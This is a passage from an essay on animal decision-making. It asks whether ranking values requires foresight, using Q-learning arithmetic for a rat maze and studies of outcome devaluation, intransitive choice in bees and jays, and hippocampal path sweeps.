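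Crayfish ancestors that put escape before feeding presumably left more offspring. The consequences of the two actions therefore explain the ranking, but they do so through what happened to earlier crayfish, which required no foresight either in the animal or in natural selection. Someone might still object that the ranking belongs to natural selection and not to the crayfish. This objection is stronger if a ranking must be the animal's own in some further sense, such as being open to change through its own experience.

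*Pleurobranchaea* passes that test. *Selective prey avoidance learning* describes earlier experiments in which slugs learned to avoid squid extract after researchers gave them electric shocks when they tried to feed on it. The slugs could also learn to distinguish the smells of squid, sea anemone and beer. A trained slug keeps its built-in order of priority, but its past now affects which smells trigger feeding.

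### How past rewards produce an ordering

Reinforcement learning describes exactly how experience can create a ranking. A reward is a number that measures how good the latest result was. In an animal, it would correspond to some brain signal. A state is the learner's situation, such as standing at the fork in the maze. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is a stored number that measures how well that action has turned out there, counting both immediate and later rewards.

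Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, changes this number after each action:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner just received, and s′ is the state it reached. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far the stored value moves after each experience. The bracketed expression is the difference between how well things have turned out and how well the old value implied they would.

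In the simplest version of the rat's maze, each trial ends when the rat eats or drinks. There is no later action to count, so the rule becomes:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Suppose food is worth 8 and water 4, the learning rate is 0.5 and both stored values start at zero. The first left turn raises the value of turning left to 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4. The second raises it to 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6, and the third to 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 7. Three right turns raise the value of turning right to 2, then 3, then 3.5. With more trials the two values would approach 8 and 4, but the rat already ranks left above right. If it takes the arm with the higher value, it turns left.

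The rat compares two actions, so step 3 holds in a modest form. Step 4 does not hold, because the rat uses no information about what is at the end of either arm. If the left arm had led to a warm nest worth 8, its stored value after three trials would also have been 7.

The full rule has a term for the next state, but using it doesn't require foresight. Suppose the rat walks down an unrewarded corridor to reach the fork, where the best stored value is 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first update gives walking down the corridor a value of 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 7 − 0) = 3.15. The rat looks up the 7 only after it has reached the fork, so it never has to predict where the corridor leads. Over many trials, value spreads backwards in this way to the early steps of long journeys.

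Researchers often describe a Q-value as the total reward that a learner can expect, so one could fairly object that the 7 is itself a prediction about the future. But it is a forecast only of how good things will be, not of what will happen. The conclusion of the foresight argument is that ranking values requires representing alternative courses of events, and a single number for each arm doesn't describe any events. A defender who accepts these numbers as representations of alternative futures can keep step 4, but the claim then requires much less than Dewey's rehearsal in imagination.

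A learner of this kind can also acquire a bad ranking. If the rat tries the right arm first and then always chooses the higher number, it will never find the food, because the left arm's value stays at zero. Programs that use Q-learning usually avoid this by choosing at random some of the time. The rat can also store separate values for being hungry and being thirsty at the fork, but it has to learn each set from experience.

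### Why animals might have evolved preferences

Spurrett argues that there are good evolutionary reasons for animals to have states that attach values to actions. An animal can do only a few things at once, and each has several kinds of benefit and drawback. Walking to a waterhole may relieve thirst, but it takes energy and time, may expose the animal to predators, and rules out other actions. The benefits vary with the animal's needs and the drawbacks with its surroundings. An animal can choose better actions more often by using internal states that track the value of each available action. For instance, actions that tend to lead to water would gain value when the animal is dehydrated, and defensive actions would gain value when it has just seen a predator.

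The argument applies the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. Spurrett adds complexity inside the body, such as coordinating muscles that can pull against each other. He says preferences will evolve only where their benefits justify the brain tissue and time they use, and where natural selection can produce them from existing traits, so he doesn't claim that every animal needs them. A capacity with only one use can work from a simple trigger, as a car's airbag does.

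These preferences rank the actions available in a situation, and an animal can use the ranking without deliberating. The animal does not need to be able to learn, since natural selection could in principle set the values in advance.

Spurrett also offers evidence that such states exist. In experiments where monkeys chose between targets by looking at them, neurons that control eye movements became more active when the monkeys expected more juice or water from a movement. Later work found that similar neurons also reflected the value of social rewards. Spurrett treats the ability to learn from reward as a sign of preferences, because such learning requires an animal to compare the reward it expected with the one it received. Bees, flies, cockroaches, ants, crabs, crayfish and lobsters all have this ability. The monkey experiments are good evidence that some brains carry value signals for actions.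 The inference from learning to preferences is less direct, because it assumes that these animals learn in roughly the way the computational theory describes.

Kim Sterelny is more sceptical about preferences in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). As Spurrett reports his argument, other creatures often gain by deceiving an animal. For example, a cuckoo's egg can closely resemble the eggs of the reed warbler whose nest it is in. The parts of a single body, however, have the same interests, so internal signals such as hunger should be reliable. Sterelny concludes that most animals can manage with drives in a relatively fixed order. They don't need preferences in his more demanding sense of desire-like states that represent the goal of an action and work together with beliefs.

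Spurrett thinks this makes the inside of the body sound simpler than it is. Artificial sweeteners, for instance, set off receptors that evolved to detect sugars an animal can digest. Temperature receptors are scattered unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four for every warm one, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. A body needs to combine these signals before it can act on being too cold overall. Parasites, and even genes within the same animal, can have conflicting interests.

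He also doubts that a fixed order of drives could settle all of an animal's choices. An animal might switch between modes such as foraging, mating and defending its territory, but it must still choose between options within each mode. Brooding herring gulls, for example, favour some eggs over others according to size, shape, colour and position. The animal also has to judge when to change modes, and very hungry animals often take risks for food that well-fed ones avoid.

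Sterelny and Spurrett disagree less than their terms suggest. Spurrett says that if the drives Sterelny describes vary in strength with the body's needs and the opportunities around it, they do much the same job as what Spurrett calls preferences. Sterelny's view does little to support the claim that ranking requires foresight, because an animal with a fixed order of drives would still have a priority ranking. But the claim could be restated in his terms to say that perhaps only a creature that represents food and water as goals can rank them, while other creatures merely have behaviours that take precedence over one another.

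### Whether orderly choice needs a common currency

Another argument about simple animals is that they choose between things with little in common, such as food, water and safety, so they seem to need to convert them all into one measure to choose consistently. Researchers call this measure a common currency. In 1996, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover reported on rats that chose between a sugar solution and electrical brain stimulation, which rats find rewarding. The rats took account of the reward they would give up, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents the value of all competing rewards on a single dimension.

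A currency contains more information than a ranking. Suppose a rat ranks food above water and water above rest. The ranking alone does not determine whether the rat would give up food to get both water and rest. If the three are worth 8, 4 and 3, the rat should take the food, because water and rest together are worth only 7. If water is worth 6 instead, the ranking is the same, but the pair is worth 9 and the rat should take the pair. The rats' approximate addition is evidence for something like these numbers, but an animal could rank three options without them.

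Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, objects that researchers use the phrase for different claims. Some of these claims describe a pattern in behaviour. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, for instance, wrote in 1986 that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires a common currency for costs and benefits. That currency is fitness, and the animal need not represent it. Shizgal and Conover instead make a claim about the process inside the rat that produces its choices. Spurrett calls the first kind of currency "ultimate" and the second "proximal", and argues that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

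Not eating its own eggs makes sense for *Pleurobranchaea*'s fitness, but the hormone that prevents it from doing so does not represent value. Similarly, many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would give them the most surviving young over a lifetime, but there is little reason to think that rewarding a bird would change how many it lays.

Spurrett also points out that scientists have made competing proposals for a proximal currency, some favoring pleasure and pain and others reward or utility. Mountaineers willingly endure a lot of pain, and most neuroscientists who study reward now think that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain processes. If so, Spurrett argues, at most one of the current proposals can be right.

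Defenders of a proximal currency have two more arguments. The first is that an animal has only one body, so rival actions must at some point compete for the same muscles, and a shared measure of value would help choose between them. But a built-in override can also make that choice. The second argument relies on brain measurements. Spurrett's later paper cites studies in which activity in the human ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracked the value of money, food, drink and social reputation. He considers these good evidence for a shared scale across a wide range of choices, but declines to defend the claim that orderly choice requires one. He also thinks that real animals probably rely on a patchwork of incomplete comparisons spread across the brain.

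The currency argument neither requires foresight nor rules it out. One of Spurrett's examples is a chess program that looks ahead to possible future positions and scores them in a common currency. The rat at the fork also has a common currency, since 7 and 3.5 are on the same scale, but its numbers come from past trials.

### How orderly simple creatures' choices are

If built-in priorities and stored values are enough for ranking, the choices of simple creatures should form an ordering at least some of the time. The rat's stored values could not by themselves produce circular preferences, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, C's cannot be higher than A's. Biologists have looked for circular preferences in several species.

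In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) gave 15 honeybees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 bees' choices were consistent with each flower having a fixed value. Shafir suggests that the three bees compared the flowers one feature at a time. A bee might ignore a small difference in depth when one flower holds more sugar water, but respond to depth when the difference is large. The other 12 bees' choices also fit this account, so they may have compared the flowers in the same way.

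Gray jays, which store food for the winter, showed a similar pattern in an Ontario park. A biologist offered 12 wild jays raisins inside wire-mesh tubes, where a bird presumably feels less safe the deeper it goes. The choices were between one raisin 28 centimetres in, two raisins 42 centimetres in and three raisins 56 centimetres in. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair:

| Choice | Average share choosing the smaller, nearer reward | Range across birds |
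|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 32–60% |

All 12 jays chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. If each option had a stable value, they should have chosen one raisin over three at least as often as they chose two over three. But no bird reliably preferred one raisin to three. Three birds chose three raisins more often than one, but this could have been due to chance once the biologist corrected for the number of tests. The jays' preferences were therefore not clearly circular, but preferring one raisin to two and two to three did not lead them to reliably prefer one to three.

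Another test of an ordering is whether adding an inferior option changes the choice between the original two. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports that it does in both species. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, ran a similar test on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no neurons. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved moulds chose their favourite food much more often after the experimenters added a third food that they liked even less than the second. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that house-hunting colonies of *Temnothorax* ants do not make this mistake in some situations.

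*Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) reports that a slime mould compared the quality of two options in a task that required sampling them repeatedly to find the better one. But *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, notes that most of the mould's choices between foods, temperatures or light levels need only a tendency to move towards or away from something. An observer can describe those choices as if the mould had preferences, but this gives little evidence about whether it stores values.

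An animal can have a consistent ordering of its options and still make choices that seem to violate it. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that people can be told about their options, but animals have to learn about them through repeated exposure, which can change their bodily state. For example, a starling that has trained with an extra source of food may choose differently because it is less hungry. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can still choose intransitively, because the options in front of it are a clue to what will be available soon.

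Some animals also choose quite consistently. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, found that mice ranked water rewards consistently when the rewards differed only in size or only in probability. The clearest inconsistencies in bees and jays came when options differed in two ways at once. A fixed value for each option would also be most useful in these cases, since the animal has to trade one feature against the other.

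Starlings provide the most direct evidence that a ranking can exist before any comparison. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, timed the birds' responses to individual options. These times accurately predicted which option a starling would take when it had a choice, and the researchers conclude that the birds did not construct their preferences at the moment of choosing. This counts against step 3, because a starling that values each option separately has an ordering even if it never sees two options together.

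People can imagine the future and still make intransitive choices, so inconsistency is a poor sign that foresight is missing. This weakens an objection that a defender of foresight could make, that the bees and jays lack a real ranking because their choices do not form a consistent order. Shafir's explanation suggests that the bees with circular preferences do compare flowers when they choose, as step 3 requires, but that this comparison keeps their choices from forming an order.

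### Actions or outcomes

The restated claim, that only a creature that represents food and water as goals can rank them, depends on what these animals are ranking. *Pleurobranchaea* puts one behaviour, feeding, before another, turning itself over, but this doesn't show that it values squid more than being the right way up. The hormone that keeps it from eating its eggs acts on the mouth, so it would presumably keep the animal from eating squid too.

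The rat's stored values are attached to its actions too. Suppose that after three trials of each arm, someone swaps the food and the water. Turning left still has a value of 7 and turning right 3.5. The rat turns left, finds water worth 4 and lowers the value of turning left to 5.5. The next trial lowers it to 4.75, and further trials bring it closer to 4. The value of turning left never falls below 3.5, so a rat that always chooses the turn with the higher value will keep going left for water indefinitely, although food worth twice as much is at the end of the other arm. A single exploratory right turn would then raise the value of turning right to 5.75 and reverse the order.

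Yet the rat does rank outcomes. Its reward signal is 8 for food and 4 for water wherever it finds them, which puts food above water without the rat having to imagine either. But this ranking takes effect only once the rat has found the food or water. It then influences the rat's next choice through the record of each arm, which can be out of date if someone has moved the food or if food is no longer worth 8 to the rat. To apply the ranking to an arm before going down it, the rat would also need to know what is there now.

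## Working out value by imagining outcomes

A rat that knows what is at the end of each arm can recalculate the arms' values every time it reaches the fork. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by that outcome's current value to the rat and adds the results, as in calculating the expected utility of a lottery. If the rat is certain that the food is on the left and the water on the right, turning left is worth 1 × 8 + 0 × 4 = 8 and turning right is worth 4. If it allows a 10% chance that someone has swapped them, left is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 and right is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. In both cases it goes left, as it would if it relied on its stored values of 7 for left and 3.5 for right.

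Now suppose the rat eats the same food in its home cage, falls ill and comes to find the food disgusting, so that it is worth 0. On its next visit to the maze, a rat that predicts outcomes gives left a value of 0 and right a value of 4, and turns right at once. A rat that relies on stored values still has 7 for left and 3.5 for right, because nothing has happened in the maze to change them. It turns left and finds food it doesn't want, and the value of turning left falls to 7 + 0.5 × (0 − 7) = 3.5, the same as right. After a second bad trial, left falls to 1.75 and the rat prefers the water on the right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rat would need seven bad trials.

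Prediction makes no difference to the rat's choice as long as the maze and the rat's tastes stay the same. It helps when something has changed since the rat last went down an arm, and the rat has learned about the change without going down that arm again.

### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists use this difference to find out how an animal is choosing. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, they train animals to work for a reward, make the reward unattractive to some of them in a separate setting, and then let them all work again without any reward. They withhold the reward because animals that received the devalued reward would soon lower the value they had stored for the work. Working without reward also lowers stored values, but equally in both groups. If the animals that no longer want the reward work less than the others, they must be using something they already knew.

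After several early attempts failed, Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams succeeded in 1981, in an experiment that Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one type of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other type for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two types, until it refused that type. When the lever was returned, rats that refused the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats that refused the free one. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one type of pellet, so neither fact could explain the difference. The rats apparently knew which pellet the lever produced.

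Other researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and people. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version of the test for mice that used two flavours of a liquid food. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they normally worked for than if they had filled up on the other.

The earlier failures probably resulted from how the rats earned their food. In those studies a pellet became available only after a set time, so pressing faster soon stopped bringing more pellets. Adams and Dickinson gave every press the same chance of producing a pellet. A later experiment compared the two arrangements while matching how often a press produced a pellet, and only the rats whose presses all had the same chance of success responded to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson conclude that rats learn what an action produces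 by noticing that the rate of reward rises and falls with the rate of the action.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats stop responding to devaluation after extended training. An overtrained rat keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. A single ordering of values no longer explains both what the rat will eat and what it will work for.

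Overtraining does not always produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. They still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit when rats are free to press throughout a session. The tone mattered because half the time it ended without a pellet. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward becomes predictable. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that sensitivity to devaluation seemed to grow with training when rewards depended on the number of presses.

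The rat at the fork may be unusually resistant to habit because it has a choice between two outcomes. Perez and Dickinson describe rats that learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution, on the kind of timed schedule that usually makes rats insensitive to devaluation. These rats still responded to devaluation, even when the experimenters tested them with only one lever present. Rats trained with a single lever did not. Experience of alternatives seems to help a rat learn what each action leads to, or keep using that knowledge. This gives some support to the idea that conflict encourages foresight, though it doesn't show that a rat needs foresight to settle a conflict.

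### When an action counts as goal-directed

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the logic of these experiments into a philosophical standard for goal-directed action. An action meets their belief criterion if it depends on knowing what the action causes, and their desire criterion if it depends on wanting that outcome. The action must also make sense given what the animal believes and wants.

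Devaluation tests the second criterion by changing what the animal wants, and an experimenter can test the first by changing what the action causes. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of a pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food. Pigeons tend to peck at such lights. The experimenter then arranges for any peck at the light to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stops pecking, but then food follows the light again and the pigeon resumes, a cycle that can continue indefinitely.

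The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might still believe that their behaviour brings food, because some food keeps arriving. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the cycle rules this out, because the pigeon goes back to pecking after trials on which not pecking brought food. The pigeon presumably wants the food and expects it when the light comes on, but its pecking is not based on a belief about what pecking does.

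Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can show whether an animal has beliefs and desires, and that the criteria neglect how animals evolved and live. Heyes and Dickinson accept the first point, because an animal may fail a test when the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. On the second, they answer that behaviour can suit an animal's surroundings without the animal having any reason for it, as with a crayfish's tail-flip. Experimenters often can't distinguish such behaviour from behaviour the animal has a reason for under normal conditions, so they have to create abnormal ones.

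The criteria are strict, and some psychologists think they include unnecessary theoretical assumptions. *GOALIATH*, which proposes a theory of goal-directed behaviour, makes this objection. The philosophical notes *Instrumental Actions* argue that habits are also directed at outcomes, because habits exist to bring about the kinds of outcome that rewarded the animal in the past. On this view, an overtrained rat still presses the lever to get food, although the food has no present influence on its pressing. This is a reasonable way to describe what habits are for, and it doesn't conflict with Heyes and Dickinson, who are asking what is happening in the individual rat.

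The criteria also don't require considering alternatives. A rat with a single lever can meet both if it knows that pressing produces a pellet and it wants the pellet, even if it never considers what would happen if it did something else.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

To calculate the value of a turn from its outcomes, a rat must already have current values for food and water. Hunger and thirst don't always supply these values automatically. In many experiments, rats that become thirsty for the first time don't immediately value water more.

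*Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Bernard Balleine published in 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. Balleine then made some of them hungry and let them press again without any reward. They pressed no more than the rats that were still well fed. But hunger changed how much other rats pressed when they had already eaten the new food while hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that the same is true in reverse, as making hungry rats less hungry has no detectable effect on pressing unless they have already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state.

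Psychologists use the term incentive learning for the way an animal learns how good a particular food or drink is in a particular state of need by consuming it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, argue that needs such as hunger and thirst also affect behaviour through places and signals that the animal associates with the reward. Incentive learning matters most for actions that the animal performs because of their consequences.

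Even the most basic needs may depend on learning. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report that young rats short of food did not look for it unless they had eaten while hungry before, and that the same was true of thirsty young rats and water. One exception is that signals rats learned to associate with salty water while thirsty can motivate them later, when their bodies lack salt.

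A rat that has learned the maze only while hungry may therefore do worse than expected on the first day it is thirsty. It might know that water is on the right but have no reason to go there, because it has never found out how good water is when it is thirsty. A few drops in its home cage could be enough to change its choice. It would learn nothing about the maze from the drink, and it would not need to imagine anything while drinking.

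An animal's values can therefore depend on knowledge in two ways. It values an action according to what it thinks the action will bring, and it values an outcome according to what it has learned about that outcome. Only the first involves predicting events. Incentive learning suggests that rats, at least, often rank outcomes from past experience and then use foresight to apply that ranking to actions. This counts against the argument that ranking values requires comparing alternative futures, since the rat already ranks food and water before it compares the arms.

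Choosing by prediction still relies on stored values, but attaches them to outcomes instead of actions. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) supports this. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, which handles taste among other things, learned to press levers and pull chains normally. But when the experimenters withheld the rewards, filling the rats up on one of them had less effect than usual on which action they chose. The rats adjusted normally when they could taste what they were earning, so they seemed to have trouble remembering what an absent food was worth.

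The philosopher John Pollock reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Evaluative Cognition*. He argues that no agent in a complex world could store its preferences as a ranking of whole situations. Just 30 features that can each be present or absent produce 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. An agent could instead store one number for each feature and add up the numbers to compare situations. It would store a separate number for a combination only when the features affect one another's value. Pollock's example is a dish of ice cream, which is less attractive if you have to eat a pickle first.

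If Pollock is right, an agent works out most of its preferences when it needs them instead of storing them as a list. This does not by itself show that ranking requires foresight, because an agent can add up the values of two situations without predicting either. A defender of foresight might still take it as support, since a calculated ranking looks like a product of reasoning. But a person can work out that she prefers a warm house with a garden to a cold one with a view without considering how she might come to live in either.

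### Two controllers in one brain

Prediction adapts much faster than stored values, but animals may still use both. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the brain uses whichever method is likely to be more accurate. They call choice by stored values "model-free" and choice by prediction "model-based". The model-based controller searches through a tree of possible actions and their results.

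Each controller has its own sources of error. Model-based evaluation makes good use of limited experience, because a single discovery about one part of the maze immediately affects the value of every route that leads there. But every further step of the search takes effort and can introduce mistakes. Stored values need no search, but they become accurate slowly because information about a reward spreads backwards one step at a time. Daw and colleagues assume that the brain tracks how uncertain each controller's estimates are and relies on the more certain one.

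This explains several results. Early in training, stored values rest on little experience, so the model-based controller guides behaviour and the rat responds to devaluation. With practice, stored values become reliable enough to guide behaviour instead. When a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray, the lever press is two steps from the food and going to the tray is only one, so the search for the second action is shorter and more accurate. In one experiment, going to the tray stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, although the effect was clear only when the researchers combined several groups of rats. When a rat has two actions that lead to two different rewards, it has less experience of each, which favours the model-based controller for longer. The theory reproduced this pattern in simulations.

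Studies of brain damage in rats support the idea of two controllers. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps rats sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damage to several other areas, including the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex, makes them insensitive to it even after moderate training. These insensitive rats still learn to work for food, which is good evidence that an animal can have stable tendencies to favour some actions without using its knowledge of what those actions will bring.

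Few researchers now think the division is as sharp as this makes it sound. Daw and colleagues kept the controllers strictly separate to isolate their hypothesis, but they note that the two surely interact, especially during learning. For instance, a resting rat's brain could use its model to simulate trips through the maze and update the stored values as if the trips had happened. The rat would then turn right out of a habit formed by foresight. Studies in which people choose in two stages also tend to find that the same person uses a mixture of the two methods.

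Perez and Dickinson have a different model, in which the two systems add their influences together, although control still passes from goals to habit with long training. They also question whether the model-based controller tracks how likely an action is to produce a reward, as it does in most theories, because rats whose presses were rewarded equally often differed in whether they responded to devaluation. Bouton objects to the idea in their model that habit learning erases the ability to act with a goal in mind. In his experiments, moving a rat to a new place or giving it an unexpected reward could restore sensitivity to devaluation, so the habit must have suppressed the rat's knowledge without destroying it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains the switch by the time searching takes as well as by which method is more certain.

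Insensitivity to devaluation is also weaker evidence than sensitivity. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a spoiled pellet has shown that it knows what the lever does, but one that keeps pressing may lack this knowledge, may not be using it, or may not remember that the pellet is spoiled. If both controllers contribute to most choices, the question of whether an animal ranked two options by foresight or by stored value may often have no simple answer.

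### Paths ahead in the rat's brain

Devaluation experiments show that rats use knowledge of outcomes, but not how they do so. A rat might consider each option in turn, or the lever might just remind it of a disgusting pellet. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, give more direct evidence. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, researchers can estimate which place the brain is representing, which is sometimes not where the rat is.

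In *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007), Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded neural activity in rats at the choice points of a maze. When a rat paused there, the position encoded by its neurons swept ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps went forwards more than backwards, which suggests they represented where the rat could go rather than where it had just been.

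Kay and colleagues found an even more regular pattern in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2020). As rats ran towards a fork, activity alternated between groups of cells that represented the two paths, switching about eight times a second. The rats did not have to pause for this to happen. The cycling looks like what Dewey called a rehearsal of competing lines of action, but each path is represented for only about an eighth of a second at a time. If the cycling is constant, it might also occur when the animal has no decision to make.

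Neural activity before the fork can also reveal which way the rat will go. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that cell activity in both regions predicted a rat's choice well above chance while the rat was still on the central stem shared by all routes. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, rats waited in a box before going to one of three wells of sand. Many cells active in the box were active again in the arena. About 64% of the box cells represented outward paths, and fewer than 4% represented only the way back.

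But representing a path is not the same as representing what is at the end of it. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* tested this with a maze in which two of four routes led to the same goal. If the cells represented the goal, their activity before the rat set off should have been similar for both routes. Instead, the activity identified which route the rat was about to take, and it revealed the destination only because each route led to one. To choose between food and water, a rat would still have to connect each route with its reward and with what that reward is worth, and other parts of the brain may do this.

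The sequences might also be by-products of a choice that the rat makes in some other way. *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2017) describes an experiment in which rats made a choice that usually, but not always, led to one of two places that might hold a reward. A planner should take into account whether a reward came after a common or a rare result of its choice. The rats did this, but less so when the researchers temporarily silenced the hippocampus. This shows that the region contributes to planning, but silencing it removes much more than the sequences.

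More targeted experiments give mixed results. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted brief bursts of hippocampal activity, during which the brain often replays paths, while rats were awake in a maze. The rats became worse at choosing an arm based on where they had just been, but not at returning to the centre. Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate place cells in mice running along a virtual track. Activating the cells for the reward zone made the mice behave as though they had reached it. These experiments show that hippocampal activity can affect what an animal does. However, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that the paths rats replayed before a choice did not match where they went next. The rats more often replayed places that had been rewarding in the past or that they had not visited recently, which suggests that replay helps to maintain memories.

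Replay usually happens when a rat is still, and it differs from the sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw, so Gillespie and colleagues' result is not direct evidence that those sweeps play no part in planning. But it shows that a sequence can represent a possible path without being part of a plan. To show that a rat chooses by comparing sweeps, researchers would need to change or remove the sweep for a particular arm and see the rat's preference shift as it would if the rat were comparing them. The experiments by Jadhav, Robinson and their colleagues come close to this but don't do it.

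Even if sweeps guide choices, they might fit Hobbes's account better than Aristotle's. The rat's brain represents one path and then the other, and the rat could choose an arm because its sweep produces a stronger response, without ever representing the two together as incompatible possibilities. Psychologists have studied whether any animal represents possibilities that way by testing whether apes and children prepare for events that exclude each other.

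### Whether means and ends require a causal model

So far the rat has needed prediction to apply its priorities to a changed situation, but not to have them. Having a means-end hierarchy, however, seems to require prediction. If the rat values the right arm because it leads to water, the rat seems to need to know that the arm leads there.

A rat that relies on stored values can value one thing because of another without any information about where either leads. The left turn gains value when food follows it, and the corridor before it then gains value from the turn. The rat values the corridor because it led to food in the past, just as a person may enjoy the smell of a particular soap because her grandmother used it.

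A second sense of "because" refers to the present. If a man keeps his umbrella only because it keeps off the rain, he should lose interest in it when he moves to a desert. How much he values the umbrella depends on how much he values staying dry and on what he thinks the umbrella does. A stored value does not record this dependence. A corridor worth 3.15 as a route to food has the same number as one worth 3.15 for its own sake. Rigoli's Alexander took up conquest to win admiration and ended up pursuing it for its own sake. He would be hard to tell apart from a man who still wanted conquest only as a means, until admiration stopped mattering to him.

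Making the end worthless is therefore a good test of whether an agent has a means-end hierarchy in the second sense. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) applied this test to a sequence of two actions in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Right after one session with the sugar, the experimenters gave half of the rats an injection that made them ill. They gave the other half the same injection six hours later, when it would not put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often.

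If the rats had valued the first action only as a means to the second, and the second only as a means to the sugar, both actions should have declined together. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward responds to signals associated with the reward, while the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned by tasting the sugar. They use the same idea to explain the psychologist Robert Rescorla's finding that rats could respond to devaluation without tasting the spoiled reward again. In his apparatus, pressing the lever or pulling the chain led directly to the food, so these actions were close to the reward.

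The rats did perform the first action less often once they had tasted the sugar, even though they had no chance to pull the chain or press the lever in the meantime. A stored value could not have changed without that practice. The rats must have kept some information connecting the first action to the sugar two steps later. They did have a means-end hierarchy, but it did not work until they knew that the sugar had become worse.

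To value an action as a means, an agent needs some information about what the action brings about, as Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion requires. The need for causal information is less clear, because the rat might have only an association, so that the sight of the chain brings sugar to mind and the thought of sugar now puts it off. But an association isn't enough. An agent that treated every sign of a good thing as a means to it would water the lawn to make it rain, because wet grass and rain go together. Similarly, the pigeon that pecks at a light and so loses its food connects the light with food but is wrong about what its pecking does.

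The information about outcomes can be very limited. The rat at the fork might know only that left leads to food and right leads to water. Pollock's pickle example shows that good plans usually need more, because a plan also has side effects, which can cancel the value of reaching the goal. Someone who knew only that burning down a house produces roast pork would still have a means-end hierarchy, but it would be a foolish one.

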